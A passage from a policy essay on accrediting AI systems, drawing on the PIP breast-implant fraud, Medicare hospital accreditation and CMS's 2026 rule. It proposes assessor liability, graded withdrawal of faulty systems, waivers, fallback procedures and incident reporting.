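A narrower protection would address both problems. The law could bar developers from suing over an adverse finding made in good faith, and cap the damages a negligent assessor pays to injured people. It could also require assessors to carry insurance up to the cap, which would give insurers a reason to check how well assessors work. The EU's AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

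Four AI industry trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called for oversight that exposes auditors to "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The federal draft would let the licensing body suspend or revoke an IVO's licence, but a similar threat did not keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat.

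### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The implants carried the EU's CE mark because the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received them. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, PIP went into liquidation, and a court later convicted its founder of fraud.

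Many of the women turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation because PIP could not pay. As the notified body, TÜV Rheinland was required by EU law to examine the design documents, approve PIP's quality system and inspect the company periodically to check that it followed that system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone.

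In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court accepted that their work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to each country's law.

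National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in 2020 it held in another case that patients could in principle sue a negligent notified body. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court annulled that reversal in 2018. In May 2021, a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

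The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closed some of the gaps. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for potential claims, which matters because PIP's insurance had covered only harm that occurred in France. The regulation still leaves much of the law on notified bodies' liability to individual countries, so a patient's chance of compensation could again depend on where she sues.

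An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for accreditation and supplying customers with a cheaper one. An assessor that examined only documents and a test copy would miss it. The assessor should therefore run unannounced tests on the version customers are using and check the developer's records of which model handled their requests. The law should also state that the assessor owes a duty of care to the people the system affects, so that they do not spend a decade finding out whether it does.

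### Hospitals that kept their accreditation

Medicare accreditors have sometimes left accreditation in place after the government found serious danger. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2017 that the Joint Commission had revoked the accreditation of fewer than 1 percent of the hospitals that violated Medicare's requirements in 2014. More than 30 hospitals that kept full accreditation had violations that had caused, or were likely to cause, serious injury or death.

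CMS gives a similar account of three hospitals in the article. Their safety problems were so severe that the agency terminated two of them from Medicare. The accreditor did not change the status of any of the three, so all of them could keep advertising themselves as fully accredited. Patients had no easy way to tell that the government and the accreditor disagreed.

CMS rarely terminates accredited facilities. Between January 2015 and September 2023, it involuntarily terminated 58, including hospitals, hospices and dialysis centres. In most cases, state inspectors found dangerous faults within 60 days of a reaccreditation survey that had missed them. Some of those inspections were the look-back surveys that CMS has decided to abandon, so it will depend more on complaints to discover such cases.

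Under the 2026 rule, an accreditor must revoke a facility's accreditation within five business days after CMS sends written notice that it has involuntarily terminated the facility from Medicare. The accreditor may not accredit the facility again until CMS has readmitted it. One commenter asked for ten business days, but CMS kept the limit at five. The requirement takes effect in June 2027 and does not apply to facilities that leave Medicare voluntarily.

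A terminated facility must also go through the state agency to be readmitted, even if it previously used a private accreditor. It must show that it has fixed the cause of the termination and that the problem is unlikely to recur. Only the state agency oversees it until CMS approves a new agreement, including during a "reasonable assurance period" whose length CMS decides. Another advantage is that the state's findings become public, whereas federal law keeps most accreditors' survey reports confidential.

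The rule closes an obvious loophole, but it takes effect very late, because CMS normally terminates a facility only after it has failed to correct several serious deficiencies. Until then, a dangerous hospital can lose its deemed status and still display the accreditor's seal. The accreditor may also escape any penalty, because CMS says it would rather stop recognising the facility's accreditation and work separately with the accreditor to find out what went wrong.

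An AI regime should act before the final sanction. If the approving authority finds a serious fault in a system, it should show the fault on the public list the same day, whether or not the assessor agrees. The authority should then have a different assessor, or its own staff, decide whether the system can return.

### Why it is harder to withdraw an AI system

When an AI system is withdrawn, all its deployers need a replacement at the same time. Suppose 400 hospitals each use the referral system for 1,000 letters a week. If a clinician needs three minutes to read a letter, reading them all would take 50 hours a week at each hospital and 20,000 hours in total. One hospital could probably borrow staff or hire temporary workers, but there would not be enough people if all 400 tried to do so in the same week.

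The effect could spread much further if the fault lay in a general-purpose model, because the same model might also draft discharge letters, answer patients' questions and run inside competing suppliers' products. A hospital that switched suppliers could end up using the same faulty model.

An authority that expects this much disruption will hesitate to act, as FedRAMP did when agencies already relied on Microsoft's product. But if it acts without preparation, a hospital that suddenly loses its system may leave urgent letters unread. The authority therefore has to make withdrawal manageable before anything goes wrong.

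### What a workable withdrawal rule needs

The authority's response should depend on how serious the fault is. It could adapt Medicare's grades as follows:

| Fault | New customers | Existing deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | May adopt the system | May continue while the developer makes repairs by a fixed date |
| Serious | May not adopt it | Must add checks, and switch if the developer misses the deadline |
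| Immediate danger | May not adopt it | Must stop the affected use at once, unless they have a waiver |

Withdrawing only the affected use would often be enough. If the referral system fails on handwritten letters, hospital staff could read those themselves and let the system sort the rest.

**Notice.** Developers should keep an up-to-date list of the deployers using each version, including those that reach it through another company's product. When the authority acts, every deployer should receive a message identifying the version and the dangerous use, with instructions and a deadline. The deadline needs a clear starting point. Accreditors asked CMS whether their five days would begin when it sent a notice or when somebody read it, and CMS answered that an emailed notice counts as received immediately.

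Before adopting a system for high-risk work, a deployer should have another way to do that work, such as an earlier accredited version, a second product or a manual procedure. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the same fault, and a second product only if it does not depend on the same model. The deployer should also practise working without the system. Otherwise, staff may lose the skill, or nobody may know the old procedure. A hospital that uses a system to sort letters, for example, could sort them without it for one day every few months. Small clinics could share a reserve team, but it would need enough people to help several clinics at once.

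The authority could grant a time-limited waiver when stopping use of a system would be more dangerous than continuing. If a hospital's staff could read only half the letters each week without it, some urgent letters would have to wait. The authority could let that hospital keep using the system for 30 days if a clinician checked every letter marked as routine from the most dangerous categories. The waiver should name the hospital, appear on the public list and expire automatically. The authority might allow one renewal if the hospital showed progress towards a replacement, but repeated renewals would turn the waiver into a second form of accreditation. A waiver should excuse the hospital from the penalty for using an unaccredited system, but patients harmed by the hospital's carelessness should still be able to sue.

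A single deployer may not notice a rare fault. If a software error makes the system wrongly mark one urgent letter in every 10,000 letters, a hospital with 1,000 letters a week will see this about once every ten weeks and may attribute it to chance. The 400 hospitals together will see about 40 cases a week. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on incidents and real-world use, which requires somebody to collect incident reports.

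Deployers should report serious harm, and incidents that could have caused it, to the authority as well as the developer. If only the developer received these reports, it could hide a pattern. The authority should pass the reports to the assessor, which can then retest the system and learn what its first examination missed.

Deployers may hesitate to report incidents because a report could help a patient sue them. The law could prevent courts from treating the report itself as an admission of fault, while still letting patients use medical records and other evidence of what happened. In Connecticut, a company that fails to make a required correction cannot use its verification in court. A similar rule could strip any legal benefit of accreditation from a developer or deployer that concealed a serious incident.
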